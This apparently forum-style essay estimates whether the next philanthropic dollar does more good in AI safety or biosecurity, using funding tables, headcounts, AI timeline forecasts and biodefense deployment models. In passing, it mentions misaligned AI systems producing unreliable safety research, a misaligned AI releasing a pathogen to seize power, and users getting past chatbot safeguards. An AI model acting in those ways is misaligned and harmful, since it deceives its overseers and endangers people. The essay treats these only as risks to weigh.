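Money spent before the price of labour falls is less cost-effective. Suppose the field spends $3 billion on 500 human careers and later spends another $3 billion on AI labour at a tenth of the price. The total is then equivalent to 5,500 careers, 11 times the original 500, so each human career makes up a smaller share of the work. With Denkenberger's average inputs, hiring a person now would cost about $6 million per microdoom instead of $600,000, while AI labour bought later would still cost about $600,000 per microdoom.

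This favours saving money for later, or paying now for things that AI labour can't easily replace, such as people who can check the AI's research. The calculation also assumes that AI does safety research reliably. If the AI systems doing the research are misaligned, more of it may create false confidence instead of safety.

When research becomes cheaper, there may also be less time to do it. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced AI makes capability research ten times as fast as it was at the start for the same computing power, and the whole transition takes 18 months. Safety research gets only 5% of the company's computing power. A donor can't directly change that share by paying salaries, but might change it by funding advocacy. The AI Futures Project, for example, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research. The donor would pay only for the campaign, while the company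 and its customers would bear most of the cost of the research.

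## When is the smaller risk the better use of the next dollar?

In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Cotra (2025), who produced the last-dollar estimate for biosecurity in 2021, advised many people to leave AI safety for biosecurity, even though she put existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, that could remove a large part of the risk. She wrote that such work is harder to find in AI safety, especially outside technical research.

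Her advice was for generalists, people who are good at operations, analysis or writing and who finish projects. She thought the move would suit those with a background in engineering or physics, and those who found it hard to tell whether their work on AI was doing any good.

Cotra warned that biosecurity was not her field and that she was partly deferring to others on the size of the biological risk. She later said she had relied on Andrew Snyder-Beattie, her colleague at the foundation. Her 1–3% therefore repeats his estimate and adds no evidence to it. Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, endorsed the advice but said he hadn't thought about it much either.

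Eli Lifland asked whether the biological figure included disasters that involve AI. Cotra guessed that it covered people who use AI to make a pathogen, but not a misaligned AI that releases one to seize power. Biodefense could help in that case too, so she thought her comparison was somewhat unfair to biosecurity. Lifland also objected that percentages of existential risk leave out other things that depend on AI, such as who holds power and how good the future is if humanity survives. Cotra accepted this as a strong reason for people who work on those questions to keep working on them. But she replied that most generalists in AI safety work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, where the comparison is fair.

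David Thorstad repeated his doubts about existential risk from biology and said he had struggled to get anyone to name a specific threat. Snyder-Beattie named mirror life in reply.

### The break-even ratio

Cotra didn't say how much more neglected or tractable biosecurity would have to be. A simple model can supply the missing numbers. If returns are logarithmic, as in Denkenberger's estimates for AI safety, the next dollar achieves:

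**risk removed = R × k ÷ S**

R is the size of the risk, S is what the field already spends, and k is tractability, the percentage of the risk that the field removes if spending rises by 1%. If k is 0.04, 1% more spending removes 0.04% of the risk, and doubling spending removes about 3%, which is Denkenberger's average for AI safety.

Biosecurity is the better use of the next dollar if its R × k ÷ S is higher. Rearranging the terms gives a test:

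**AI spending ÷ biosecurity spending > (AI risk ÷ biological risk) × (k for AI ÷ k for biosecurity)**

In the middle of Cotra's ranges, AI risk is 25% and biological risk is 2%, so AI risk is 12.5 times as large. If both fields are equally tractable, the next dollar does more good in biosecurity only when AI safety spending is more than 12.5 times biosecurity spending. If tractability (k) is three times as high for biosecurity, that threshold falls to about 4.2 times.

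At equal tractability, the ends of Cotra's ranges give thresholds from 6.7 to 30, and the estimates of the forecasting tournament's groups give thresholds from 3 to 32. The objections to her argument also change the threshold. If cases where misaligned AI systems use pathogens make up 2 percentage points of the AI risk, and biodefense works equally well in those cases, then biosecurity addresses a 4% risk and the threshold halves to about 6. If Lifland is right that AI also determines how good the future will be, and this matters as much as avoiding catastrophe, the threshold doubles to 25. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts and puts biological risk at 0.2% gets a threshold of 125.

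### Counting the money

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the count for each field. In 2025, it spent 5.4 times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity. The ratio for 2026 is about 6.7, comparing the $1 billion it expected to commit to AI over the whole year with the $150 million it had already committed to biosecurity by September. If the foundation's staff shared Cotra's view of the risks and used this formula, their 2025 budget would imply that they consider biosecurity 2.3 times as tractable as AI safety. But the budgets also reflect which good proposals arrived and how many staff could assess them, so they are weak evidence of what the staff believe.

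Other philanthropists favour AI more heavily. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety, whose donations total about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice. For example, Dustin Moskovitz is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and also supplies $29 million of this year's main grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund doesn't expect the overlaps to change the overall picture.

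Several of these funders give little to biosecurity. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025 and ended the year with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its money to AI, about 12 times the 7% it gave to biosecurity.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026 and counts all of this as AI safety. But the money comes from an "AI resilience" programme, which the foundation says covers biosecurity, including preparation for natural outbreaks. One grant of $17.2 million went to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, work that few people would call AI safety if another foundation had paid for it.

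Moving the SecureBio grant to the biosecurity column, alongside Coefficient Giving's $150 million, brings the biosecurity total for 2026 to about $167 million. This total leaves out Sentinel Bio, another biosecurity funder, and anything Coefficient Giving commits after September, so the true ratio is probably lower.

| What counts as spending | AI safety | Biosecurity | Ratio | How many times as tractable biosecurity must be to win |
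|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $1 billion | $150 million | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Known philanthropy, 2026 | $1.84 billion | $167 million | 11 | 1.1 |
| The same, if half the OpenAI Foundation's money is for biosecurity | $1.73 billion | $275 million | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Known philanthropy plus a hypothetical $1 billion inside AI companies | $2.84 billion | $167 million | 17 | 0.7 |

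The last column assumes Cotra's middle figures for the risks. Every ratio in the table is above 4.2, so biosecurity is the better use of the next dollar under every way of counting if it is three times as tractable. If the fields are equally tractable, biosecurity is the better use only in the bottom row.

Manifund's list has no figure for safety work inside AI companies. On these numbers, about $250 million of such spending would push the ratio past 12.5. Whether a donor should count it depends on what the donor plans to fund. A company's own researchers may already be studying how to read a model's internal reasoning, so a grant for the same research adds less. But they can't replace an outside group that checks the company's claims, so a donor to that group can mostly ignore the company's spending. Government budgets raise the same problem for biosecurity on a much larger scale.

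Some contributions don't have a clear dollar value. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. A credit probably costs a company less than its list price, and a laboratory can use only a limited number. Counting the full £200 million as biosecurity spending would more than double the field's total for 2026, even if the laboratory would have paid for only a tenth of that computing itself.

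The totals may soon be out of date. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donors, and NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* mentions Anthropic's expected stock market listing as one possible source, since it would let staff sell shares. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, enough for $37–100 billion of giving a year. It is unclear how much of this will reach AI safety, since some assets are hard to sell, giving may be slow, and other causes will receive some of the money. If AI safety received 5% of the lower yearly figure, its philanthropic funding would double, and the next dollar would do half as much good. If the new donors split their money between the fields in the same proportion as the old ones, the value of the next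 dollar would fall equally in both, and the ranking wouldn't change.

Future spending matters even to someone giving today, because S should be the total a field will spend before the danger arrives. Yearly budgets give the right ranking only if they are in the same ratio as the two fields' long-run totals.

### Is biosecurity twice as tractable?

For most ways of counting philanthropy, biosecurity is the better use of the next dollar if its k is at least one to two times as high as AI safety's. Advocates of biosecurity usually claim more than that. Snyder-Beattie's team believes its plan can cut the worst biological risks by at least half. If that took a tenfold increase in spending, each doubling would remove about 15% of the original risk, five times Denkenberger's 3% for AI safety.

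But the tenfold increase is invented, and Denkenberger's range for AI safety runs from 0.1% to 10%. At 10%, biosecurity would be only 1.5 times as tractable as AI safety. It would then be the worse use of the next dollar by Coefficient Giving's ratio for 2025, but the better use by the ratio for all known philanthropy. Cotra judges that biosecurity offers more straightforward work, which is a reason to expect a higher k, but a weaker one than it seems, because straightforward work can still fail to address the scenarios that matter.

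### Counting people

Cotra was advising people about jobs, so headcounts fit her argument better than budgets. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, Chris Bakerlee, who works on Snyder-Beattie's team, counts about 160 people worldwide whose full-time job is to reduce existential risk from biology. Possibly fewer than 30 people work specifically on defense in depth.

For comparison, Bakerlee says that more than 200 organisations work on AI safety. If they employ an average of ten people each, the field has 2,000 workers, which is 12.5 times 160. With four people each, the ratio would be 5. Safety teams at AI companies may raise the number, again depending on whether they do the same kind of work.

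The figure of 30 covers only part of biodefense, so comparing it with all 2,000 people in AI safety, a ratio of about 67 to one, makes biodefense look far more neglected. AI safety also has specialities with a handful of researchers, and an analyst can make almost any cause look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. The comparison makes sense only if the analyst also narrows the biological risk to the part that defense in depth could address.

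### When one funder's money replaces another's

The formula assumes that the next dollar adds to S. But if a gift leads another philanthropist to give less, part of it in effect goes somewhere the donor didn't choose.

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a group that detects new pathogens, and a large foundation would otherwise have given the group $6 million. The group is only $4 million better off, and the foundation has $6 million to spend on something else. If the foundation's next-best grants do half as much good per dollar as funding the group, the gift does as much good as $7 million that displaced no other funding. If the foundation has too few staff to find other grants soon, and the delay means its $6 million does only a tenth as much good as it would have done at the group, the gift does as much good as $4.6 million.

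Displacement can also move money between causes. If the foundation returns the $6 million to a common budget and divides it as Coefficient Giving divided its money in 2026, about $5.2 million goes to AI safety and $0.8 million to biosecurity. The donor's $10 million gift to biosecurity then adds only about $4.8 million to that cause. A donor who disagrees with the foundation's priorities should therefore look for work that the foundation has rejected or is unlikely to find.

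The grant to SecureBio may have displaced other funding, since Coefficient Giving already supported the group's detection work. But SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* suggests that at least part of the money was additional. The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but it ran well below that because of the cost of sequencing supplies, which existing funders had evidently not fully covered.

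The grant should also cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every three days, a warning eleven days sooner arrives when about a thirteenth as many people are infected. SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from better transport, automation and data processing, without new research. After a year, a donor can check whether the grant cut the delay to three days.

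One philanthropist's gift can also bring in another's. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, tentatively offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, if other funders matched it. If those funders would otherwise have fallen just short, a donor who made up the difference would also have secured Tallinn's $10 million. That money is a gain only to the extent that Tallinn wouldn't have spent it on something equally good.

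### Are there enough people to spend it?

A field can have money and still lack people to use it. The forum post *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more people work on it* says biosecurity has a clear plan and available funding but too few entrepreneurial people to lead large projects. It suggests that the next three to five such people who are undecided should choose biosecurity over AI, partly because AI safety has a greater shortage of specialists, such as machine-learning researchers and diplomats. Bakerlee likewise thinks commitment and judgement are usually scarcer than technical expertise. By his count, only about ten people work full-time on policy to prevent mirror life.

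If this is right, a worker and a donor can reasonably choose different fields. Suppose that each biosecurity project needs a capable leader and $5 million a year, and that the field has 30 such leaders, so it can use $150 million a year. Another $5 million would achieve little unless a 31st leader joined. Cotra's advice to generalists could therefore be sound even if a donor's next dollar did more good in AI safety. A donor who still prefers biosecurity could pay for recruitment, which Bakerlee includes among his ten projects.

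The budgets partly support this view. Dividing $167 million by 160 people gives about $1 million per full-time worker. If a career lasts 20 years, that is more than three times the yearly cost of a researcher in Denkenberger's model. But some of the money buys equipment or covers several years, and the field may have grown since Bakerlee's count.

Yet the field has taken in money faster than its main funder predicted. In *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*, published in April 2026, Bakerlee (2026) expected the funder's biosecurity team to direct more than $100 million that year. He also complained that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for funding. By September the team had committed more than $150 million. This is evidence against a hard limit near $100 million, but it doesn't show that the last grants were as good as the first.

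AI safety also has too few founders and grantmakers. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and has started a programme to find people who could found new AI safety organisations. Its grants have still grown, and include $160 million for Resolution, a new group that wants to use AI systems to help with alignment theory. Coefficient Giving is also encouraging its grantees to spend more on computing power and salaries.

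AI safety can spend more on computing power without hiring many more people, much as biosecurity can with respirators. But if a field doubles everyone's pay and nobody new joins, S doubles while the amount of work stays the same. The next dollar then does half as much good because labour costs twice as much, although the formula would count the drop as an effect of crowding. A volunteer's contribution would be worth as much as before.

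### Where logarithmic returns fail

Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, but the formula assumes that the first dollars always do the most good, which makes a neglected field look attractive. Bakerlee wants at least three countries, with a combined 500 million people, to have enough protective equipment by the end of 2027 to cover all critical workers for at least six months. Gryphon Scientific recommended 58 million respirators for the United States. At the same rate per person, Bakerlee's goal would require about 85 million, which would cost roughly $850 million even at the hoped-for price of $10 each. That is more than five times what Coefficient Giving had committed to all biosecurity by September.

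Suppose, for simplicity, that a stockpile costs $800 million and is useless if it is any smaller. A donor who expects the fundraising to stall at $150 million should give it nothing. The project's severe neglect is a reason not to give in this case, because no single gift is likely to complete the stockpile. If the final total is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1.6 billion, each $1 million has a 1 in 1,600 chance of completing the stockpile. Its expected value is then half of what each $1 million would be worth if the fundraising were certain to reach exactly $800 million.

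Real stockpiles are less extreme, because a partial one still protects some workers. But the threshold matters most in the worst pandemics, which also contribute most to existential risk.

Other projects do nearly all their good when they reach a single goal, and little afterwards. Bakerlee wants someone to develop instructions for turning an ordinary bedroom into a clean room, in case a pathogen persists in outdoor air. Rough tests with tape and towels have already cut the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold. The goal is a guide that untrained households can follow to achieve a 1,000-fold reduction for a week. Funding a reliable guide could be an extremely good use of money, but a second guide would add little. A donor who applied a logarithmic curve to this project would undervalue the work before the guide exists and overvalue it afterwards.

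AI safety has thresholds too. A campaign for a law on AI testing may achieve very little if it falls one vote short. The curve is more reasonable for a whole field than for one project, because the jumps from many projects at different stages partly average out. Biosecurity, with about 160 people, has fewer projects to average over, and a single large stockpile could dominate its budget.

When the threshold is known, donors can make their gifts conditional, as Tallinn did on a smaller scale. Each would pledge a share of the stockpile's cost and pay only if the pledges covered the whole critical workforce. Until then, they could keep the money available for other work.

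## How do AI timelines change the value of biodefense?

The respirator estimate assumed that a stockpile would protect people for 20 years. Many people in AI safety expect the AI transition, the period when AI systems take over most skilled work, to arrive much sooner. Some conclude that biodefense has too little time left to be worth funding.

AI timelines, which are probability distributions over when the transition will happen, can change the value of a biodefense project in four ways:

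- An early transition may leave fewer years in which the project can help.
- A slow project may be ready only after the transition, when it is too late to matter.
- AI may raise biological risk before the transition, which makes each year of protection worth more.
- The transition may end the need for the project, either because well-behaved AI systems build far better defenses or because misaligned ones take control.

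### A simple model

Suppose a measure takes three years to put in place and then removes a fifth of biological risk every year until the transition. Its value is:

**risk removed = yearly risk × share removed × (years until the transition − years to deploy)**

If the transition comes before the measure is ready, the measure removes no risk. With a yearly existential risk of 0.1%, each year of protection removes 0.02 percentage points. The measure takes three years to prepare, so a transition in year 5 leaves two years of protection, worth 0.04 percentage points, while a transition in year 15 leaves twelve years, worth 0.24 percentage points. The earlier date cuts the time before the transition by two-thirds but the measure's value by five-sixths, because preparation takes equally long in both cases.

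If AI raises the yearly risk to 0.5%, the measure removes 20 basis points even when the transition comes in year 5, nearly as much as in the fifteen-year case with the lower risk. A sixfold rise in the yearly risk would make the two reductions equal. The two surveys on AI and human-caused epidemics gave mixed evidence for a rise that large, and neither covered existential risk.

The 0.1% is a round number and a high one. The biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament implied a risk about an eighth as large. Using their estimate would divide the basis points here by about eight, but the ratios between early and late transitions would stay the same.

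In an appendix to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, two researchers roughly guessed how likely humanity is to avoid catastrophes other than AI takeover and extreme concentration of power. They had mainly war and biological weapons in mind. They guessed 97% and 98.5% if AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, and 95% and 95.5% if that takes until 2045. By these guesses, the extra 18 years add two or three percentage points of risk, or 0.11 to 0.17 points a year. These figures include war and disasters that damage civilisation without ending it, so the existential risk from biological threats must be smaller.

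### Why a median date misleads

People usually summarise their timelines with a median, the date by which they think the transition is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives the transition a 30% chance of coming in year 2, 30% in year 5, 20% in year 15 and 20% in year 40. The median is year 5, and the measure is worth four basis points if we calculate its value from that date alone.

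Averaged over all the possible transition dates, the measure removes 14 basis points of risk, three and a half times as much as at the median date. It removes none if the transition comes in year 2, four basis points if it comes in year 5, and 24 if it comes in year 15. If the transition comes in year 40, the measure removes 40 basis points before it wears out after 20 years of use. That case has a one-in-five chance and accounts for more than half of the average.

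Real forecasts are at least as spread out as this, and they often refer to different events. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a later update, the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again. According to *Timelines to what*, an essay on how to use such forecasts, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sees roughly a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031.

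Panels of experts give much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

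The model can use both Greenblatt's dates and the expert panel's, counting from October 2026, if we treat the milestone in each forecast as the transition. Greenblatt's two dates cover only half of his probability distribution. The table fills in the other half by assumption, with 25% in year 10 and 25% in year 25. The panel's probability of a transition before 2050 is about 40%, which the table spreads evenly over the years until then.

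| Forecast | Date of transition | Chance | Average years of protection | Basis points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Year 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| | Year 3 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| | Year 10 (assumed) | 25% | 7 | 14 |
| | Year 25 (assumed) | 25% | 20 | 40 |
| | **Average** | | **6.75** | **13.5** |
| Expert panel | Before 2050 | 40% | 9 | 18 |
| | Later or never | 60% | 20 | 40 |
| | **Average** | | **16** | **31** |

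Based on the medians alone, the measure would be worth about 3 basis points on Greenblatt's dates and 40 on the panel's, a thirteenfold difference. With the full distributions, the difference is 2.3-fold, but that figure depends on the assumed half of Greenblatt's distribution. If all of that half fell in year 10, the measure would be worth 7 basis points on Greenblatt's dates, and the difference would be about 4.5-fold.

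Automating AI research also wouldn't end biological risk, because somebody would still have to turn the new abilities into vaccines, buildings and equipment. If the danger lasts five years beyond each milestone, the measure's value rises to 20 basis points using Greenblatt's dates and 35 using the panel's. Forecasters who want to discount biodefense because they expect the milestone soon therefore also need to estimate this delay.

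### What would end the danger?

*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that AI is likely to make catastrophic attacks possible before it makes protection against them widely available. A person with AI help might design a pathogen in weeks, while getting respirators to a country's critical workers takes months and improving the air in its buildings takes years. The article expects this period of special vulnerability "to be somewhere between the next 3 and 15 years".

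They don't derive this range from a forecast or a calculation, and they were recruiting fellows when they gave it. The wording is also unclear about whether the danger starts in three years or might be over by then. If the danger runs from year 3 to year 15, the measure in the model covers all of it and removes 24 basis points, but if the danger ends in year 3, the measure removes nothing.

The most detailed account of how the window could close is Carl Shulman's *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020). Shulman imagines whole populations living and working in buildings inspired by biosafety level 4 laboratories, the most secure kind. These laboratories use filters, sterilisation and air pressure to keep pathogens in, and similar methods could keep them out of homes and workplaces. Cheap genetic sequencing would give early warning, perhaps by testing the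 moisture that collects in a building's air conditioning.

Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build. Giving each American 100 square feet of protected space, about what the average person in India has at home, would cost $24–41 trillion at those prices, or roughly a year of American GDP. That doesn't include farms or factories. Shulman expects mass production to cut the price severalfold, and guesses that some rich countries could build this much space with today's technology if they had years of warning and mobilised as they did in the Second World War. He doubts they would mobilise for a speculative danger. But advanced AI and robotics could make the world richer by orders of magnitude, and then such buildings might be worth having just for cleaner air.

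Shulman describes a future in which biological risk ends, and compares the period before then to a "time of perils" with safety on the other side. Donations might bring that end closer. In the model, reaching full protection one year sooner removes that year's entire risk of ten basis points, five times as much as a measure that cuts risk by a fifth for a year. Finding cheaper ways to build protected housing could therefore be worth more than the model implies, even if the housing is built only after the transition.

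He is also fairly optimistic about the years in between, because attacks with weapons of mass destruction are rare and difficult, and societies will probably spend more on protection as the threat becomes clearer. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that trusted AI advisers could help officials act faster. During the Covid pandemic, for example, America's public health agency kept others from testing for the virus while its own test was failing. Better advice could shorten the deployment time in the model if officials listened to it. Wiblin objected that many people wouldn't trust such a system even with an excellent record, and that politics is often a struggle for power, which good information doesn't resolve.

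### Does AI make biology more dangerous first?

Michael Dickens argues in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) that the years before superintelligent AI can protect humanity from engineered pandemics will be more dangerous than they would be if AI stopped improving. He is replying to people who want to build superintelligent AI quickly to get that protection.

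Dickens thinks the serious problem is that AI speeds up biology as a whole. He also thinks that some people will get around chatbots' safeguards and that some developers won't have good ones, but he calls these minor problems. He believes that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, and that general scientific progress brings that knowledge closer even if no AI system ever helps with a weapon. If humanity would otherwise acquire that knowledge within a century, and AI compresses a century of progress into ten years, humanity will acquire it by 2036. Governments and scientists would also have ten years to respond instead of a hundred.

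On this account, biological risk depends on how far science has advanced, so having fewer years before an AI transition doesn't reduce it. Suppose a century of progress carries a 2% existential risk. At the normal pace that is 0.02% a year, and at ten times the pace it is 0.2% a year for a decade. A measure that removes a fifth of the risk could remove at most 40 basis points in either case. If it takes three years to deploy and is then maintained, it removes 39 basis points over the century or 28 over the decade. If it takes eight years, it removes 37 over the century but only 8 over the decade. So if Dickens is right, short timelines eliminate most of the value of slow measures but much less of the value of fast ones.

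Dickens also sees a trade-off with AI takeover. The period of high biological risk is shortest if AI goes quickly from helping biologists to controlling everything, but a fast change also leaves people the least time to make AI safe. The futures with the lowest biological risk therefore have the highest takeover risk, so a funder who expects fast progress has to consider both.

Commenters objected that he assumes AI will speed up biology without speeding up the institutions that manage it. One suggested steering AI towards defensive uses, such as monitoring for signs of an attack, which could gain time even if it didn't solve the problem. Another thought that some states have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but have had no reason to. In that case AI adds less to the danger from states, and the worry is that it could give the same ability to groups that do want to end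 the world.

Dickens goes further and claims that once people know how to make such a pathogen, only an AI with complete control over science could remove the risk. Shulman's buildings are a counterexample, at least in principle, since they would protect people without controlling what anyone knows. Dickens sets aside the balance between attack and defense because the ability to make such a pathogen would rise from zero regardless. But that balance still matters, because the chance that a release kills everyone depends on how many people have clean air to breathe.

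### Do short timelines make other work useless?

Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from short timelines, which is that nothing except AI work is worth doing. In 2025 Clatterbuck and Moran of Rethink Priorities set out this argument in order to reject it, and the biodefense fellowship's organisers rely on their reply. It has three premises:

1. The AI transition is a bottleneck. Nearly all the value of the future depends on it, and other causes have little effect of their own.
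2. If so, the only effective work is work that makes the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, makes the transition go well.

Clatterbuck and Moran reply to the bottleneck argument that the AI transition may be long and uneven, with many separate changes instead of a single event. New inventions still need factories, permits and a public willing to use them. They recall that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in human extinction, barbarism or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. Nuclear weapons did change the world, but older tools such as diplomacy remained valuable. If there is, say, a 10% chance that misaligned AI destroys everything, other work still matters in the remaining 90% of cases.

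The second premise overlooks the condition humanity will be in when it reaches the transition, which matters particularly for biodefense. Even if everything depends on the transition, a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population two years before it could leave governments too weak or too hostile to each other to manage AI well. A respirator stockpile that limited such a pandemic would therefore help the transition, even though it would not be classed as AI work.

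Clatterbuck and Moran make a similar reply to the third premise. Pathogen surveillance and the international agreements behind it might also be useful in an AI crisis. Direct AI work faces the same uncertainty that supposedly makes all other work useless, since nobody knows what the technology or the politics will look like. Some direct AI work may also speed up dangerous development.

These replies rebut the claim that biodefense becomes useless. In the model, that happens only if the transition is nearly certain to come before the measure is ready. The replies don't show that biodefense is the better choice, a comparison Clatterbuck and Moran deliberately left aside. Critics accept most of their argument but say that AI still outweighs nearly everything else because the stakes are so high. A 50–90% loss in a cause's value would be enough to redirect a great deal of money, and moving the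 transition from year 15 to year 5 reduces the value of the measure in the model by 83%. If the measure did twice as much good per dollar as AI safety before that change, it would do about a third as much afterwards, assuming that AI safety's value stayed the same.

AI can also make a project more valuable. Rules that make it harder to buy the materials for a biological weapon achieve little while hardly anyone knows how to use those materials. If AI supplies the knowledge, getting the materials becomes the main obstacle. A uniform discount for every cause outside AI would not account for this.

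### Which measures arrive in time?

AI timelines affect biodefense measures differently because some take much longer to deploy than others. The order of the measures in the table below is based on what is known about each one, but the exact deployment times are assumptions. Each measure lasts at most 20 years, and the last column averages over the same four dates as the Greenblatt forecast above.

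| Measure | Years to deploy | Years of protection if the transition comes in year 5 | In year 15 | Average over Greenblatt's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpile | 1 | 4 | 14 | 7.75 |
| Wider pathogen detection | 2 | 3 | 13 | 7.25 |
| Filters or far-UVC in most public buildings | 5 | 0 | 10 | 6.25 |
| New broad-spectrum vaccines | 8 | 0 | 7 | 4.75 |

Respirators are available soonest because factories already make them. Tested instructions for turning a bedroom into a clean room could be ready about as soon, since they require experiments and clear writing but no new industry. Detection laboratories are already running, so a grant can extend them fairly quickly. Installing equipment in most public buildings takes years, and a new vaccine has to go through development and trials. Projects that wait for a public budget may take longer than the times in the table.

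If the transition were certain to come in year 5, a funder would have no reason to support the two slow measures, however good they are. With Greenblatt's dates, better air in buildings is as good as respirators if a year of its protection is worth only about a quarter more per dollar than a year of theirs. A donor whose timelines have a short median and a long tail therefore still has reason to fund some slow work.

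Short timelines also make durability less valuable. Snyder-Beattie's $10 respirator costs 50 cents a year only if people need it for its whole 20-year shelf life. If it arrives in a year and the danger ends in year 5, it protects for four years, at $2.50 a year. A donor who was sure of an early transition would have no reason to pay extra for a mask that lasts 20 years instead of ten.

Research may keep some value even if nobody finishes it in time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete alignment research to AI systems that take over later, which would then rely less on their own judgement about what to study. AI might also be able to continue a half-finished vaccine project, though trials and manufacturing would still take time. Unfinished research is probably worth much less than finished research, so short timelines are still a reason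 to avoid slow projects, but a weaker one.

### Short timelines and the value of AI safety work

Timelines change the value of AI safety work too, so a funder who discounts only biodefense will get the comparison wrong. Short timelines are often thought to favour AI safety, because few people are working on the problem yet and the risk of AI takeover is probably higher when there is less time to prepare. Forethought accepts both points but argues that they leave out half of the calculation:

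**value of preventing takeover = cut in takeover risk × value of the future if AI doesn't take over**

Its two researchers estimated the second term for full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. Both gave their highest estimate for 2035, one about 30% above their 2027 figure and the other about 50%. An early date makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more time to catch up. A project that would cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case must cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. The researchers put little weight on the exact figures and say that estimates made on another day could easily have favoured 2027.

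They conclude that experienced people who can start now probably achieve the most in scenarios where AI research is automated within a few years. They think money is more useful if automation is closer to ten years away, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train researchers or build organisations. A slower transition also makes it more likely that funders will have a long period in which to pay for safety research done by controlled AI systems.

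*Timelines to what* favors early dates more strongly, at least for decisions about how people spend their time. It considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective. With a median transition date at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the rate. Using the full distribution of dates puts the degree slightly ahead. The degree gains more if the student asks when the most important decisions about AI will be made, because Greenblatt places about 85% of their importance in 2029 or later. But the degree loses if work counts three times as much in worlds where the crucial decisions come before 2029 as in worlds where they come in 2029–2036, and a third as much in worlds where they come later. Those weights come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving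 that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says they may be completely wrong.

The table applies the same weights to Greenblatt's dates and the expert panel's to show roughly how much timelines change the overall comparison. The weights for money are invented, loosely based on Forethought's conclusion: 1 before 2029, 1.5 from 2029 to 2036, and 1 afterwards.

| | Expert panel's dates | Greenblatt's dates | Effect of the earlier dates |
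|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense measure ready in three years | 31 basis points | 13.5 basis points | Divided by 2.3 |
| A year of AI safety work, relative value | 0.53 | 1.33 | Multiplied by 2.5 |
| A dollar for AI safety, relative value | 1.07 | 1.25 | Multiplied by 1.2 |

Using Greenblatt's dates instead of the panel's multiplies the value of AI safety relative to biosecurity by nearly six for someone choosing a career and by about 2.7 for a donor. Short timelines are therefore a stronger objection to Cotra's advice that generalists should move to biosecurity than to donating to biosecurity.

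A factor of 2.7 is enough to reverse a donor's close decision. If a donor who accepted the panel's dates thought biodefense did twice as much good per dollar as AI safety, switching to Greenblatt's dates would lower that estimate to about three-quarters as much. If the donor also believed that AI would triple biological risk in the meantime, the estimate would return to about twice as much.

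## How does government money change the case for funding biodefense?

Known philanthropy for biosecurity comes to about $167 million in 2026. The American government alone spends about 40 times as much on medical countermeasures for biological, chemical and nuclear emergencies. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, puts that spending at $6.7 billion in 2025.

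Much of the money goes through a few programmes. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take promising products through late trials and approval. Project BioShield makes the first purchases of products that may have no other buyer, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores and replaces them. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* gives their recent budgets, in millions of dollars, for fiscal years that begin the previous October:

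| | 2025 | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
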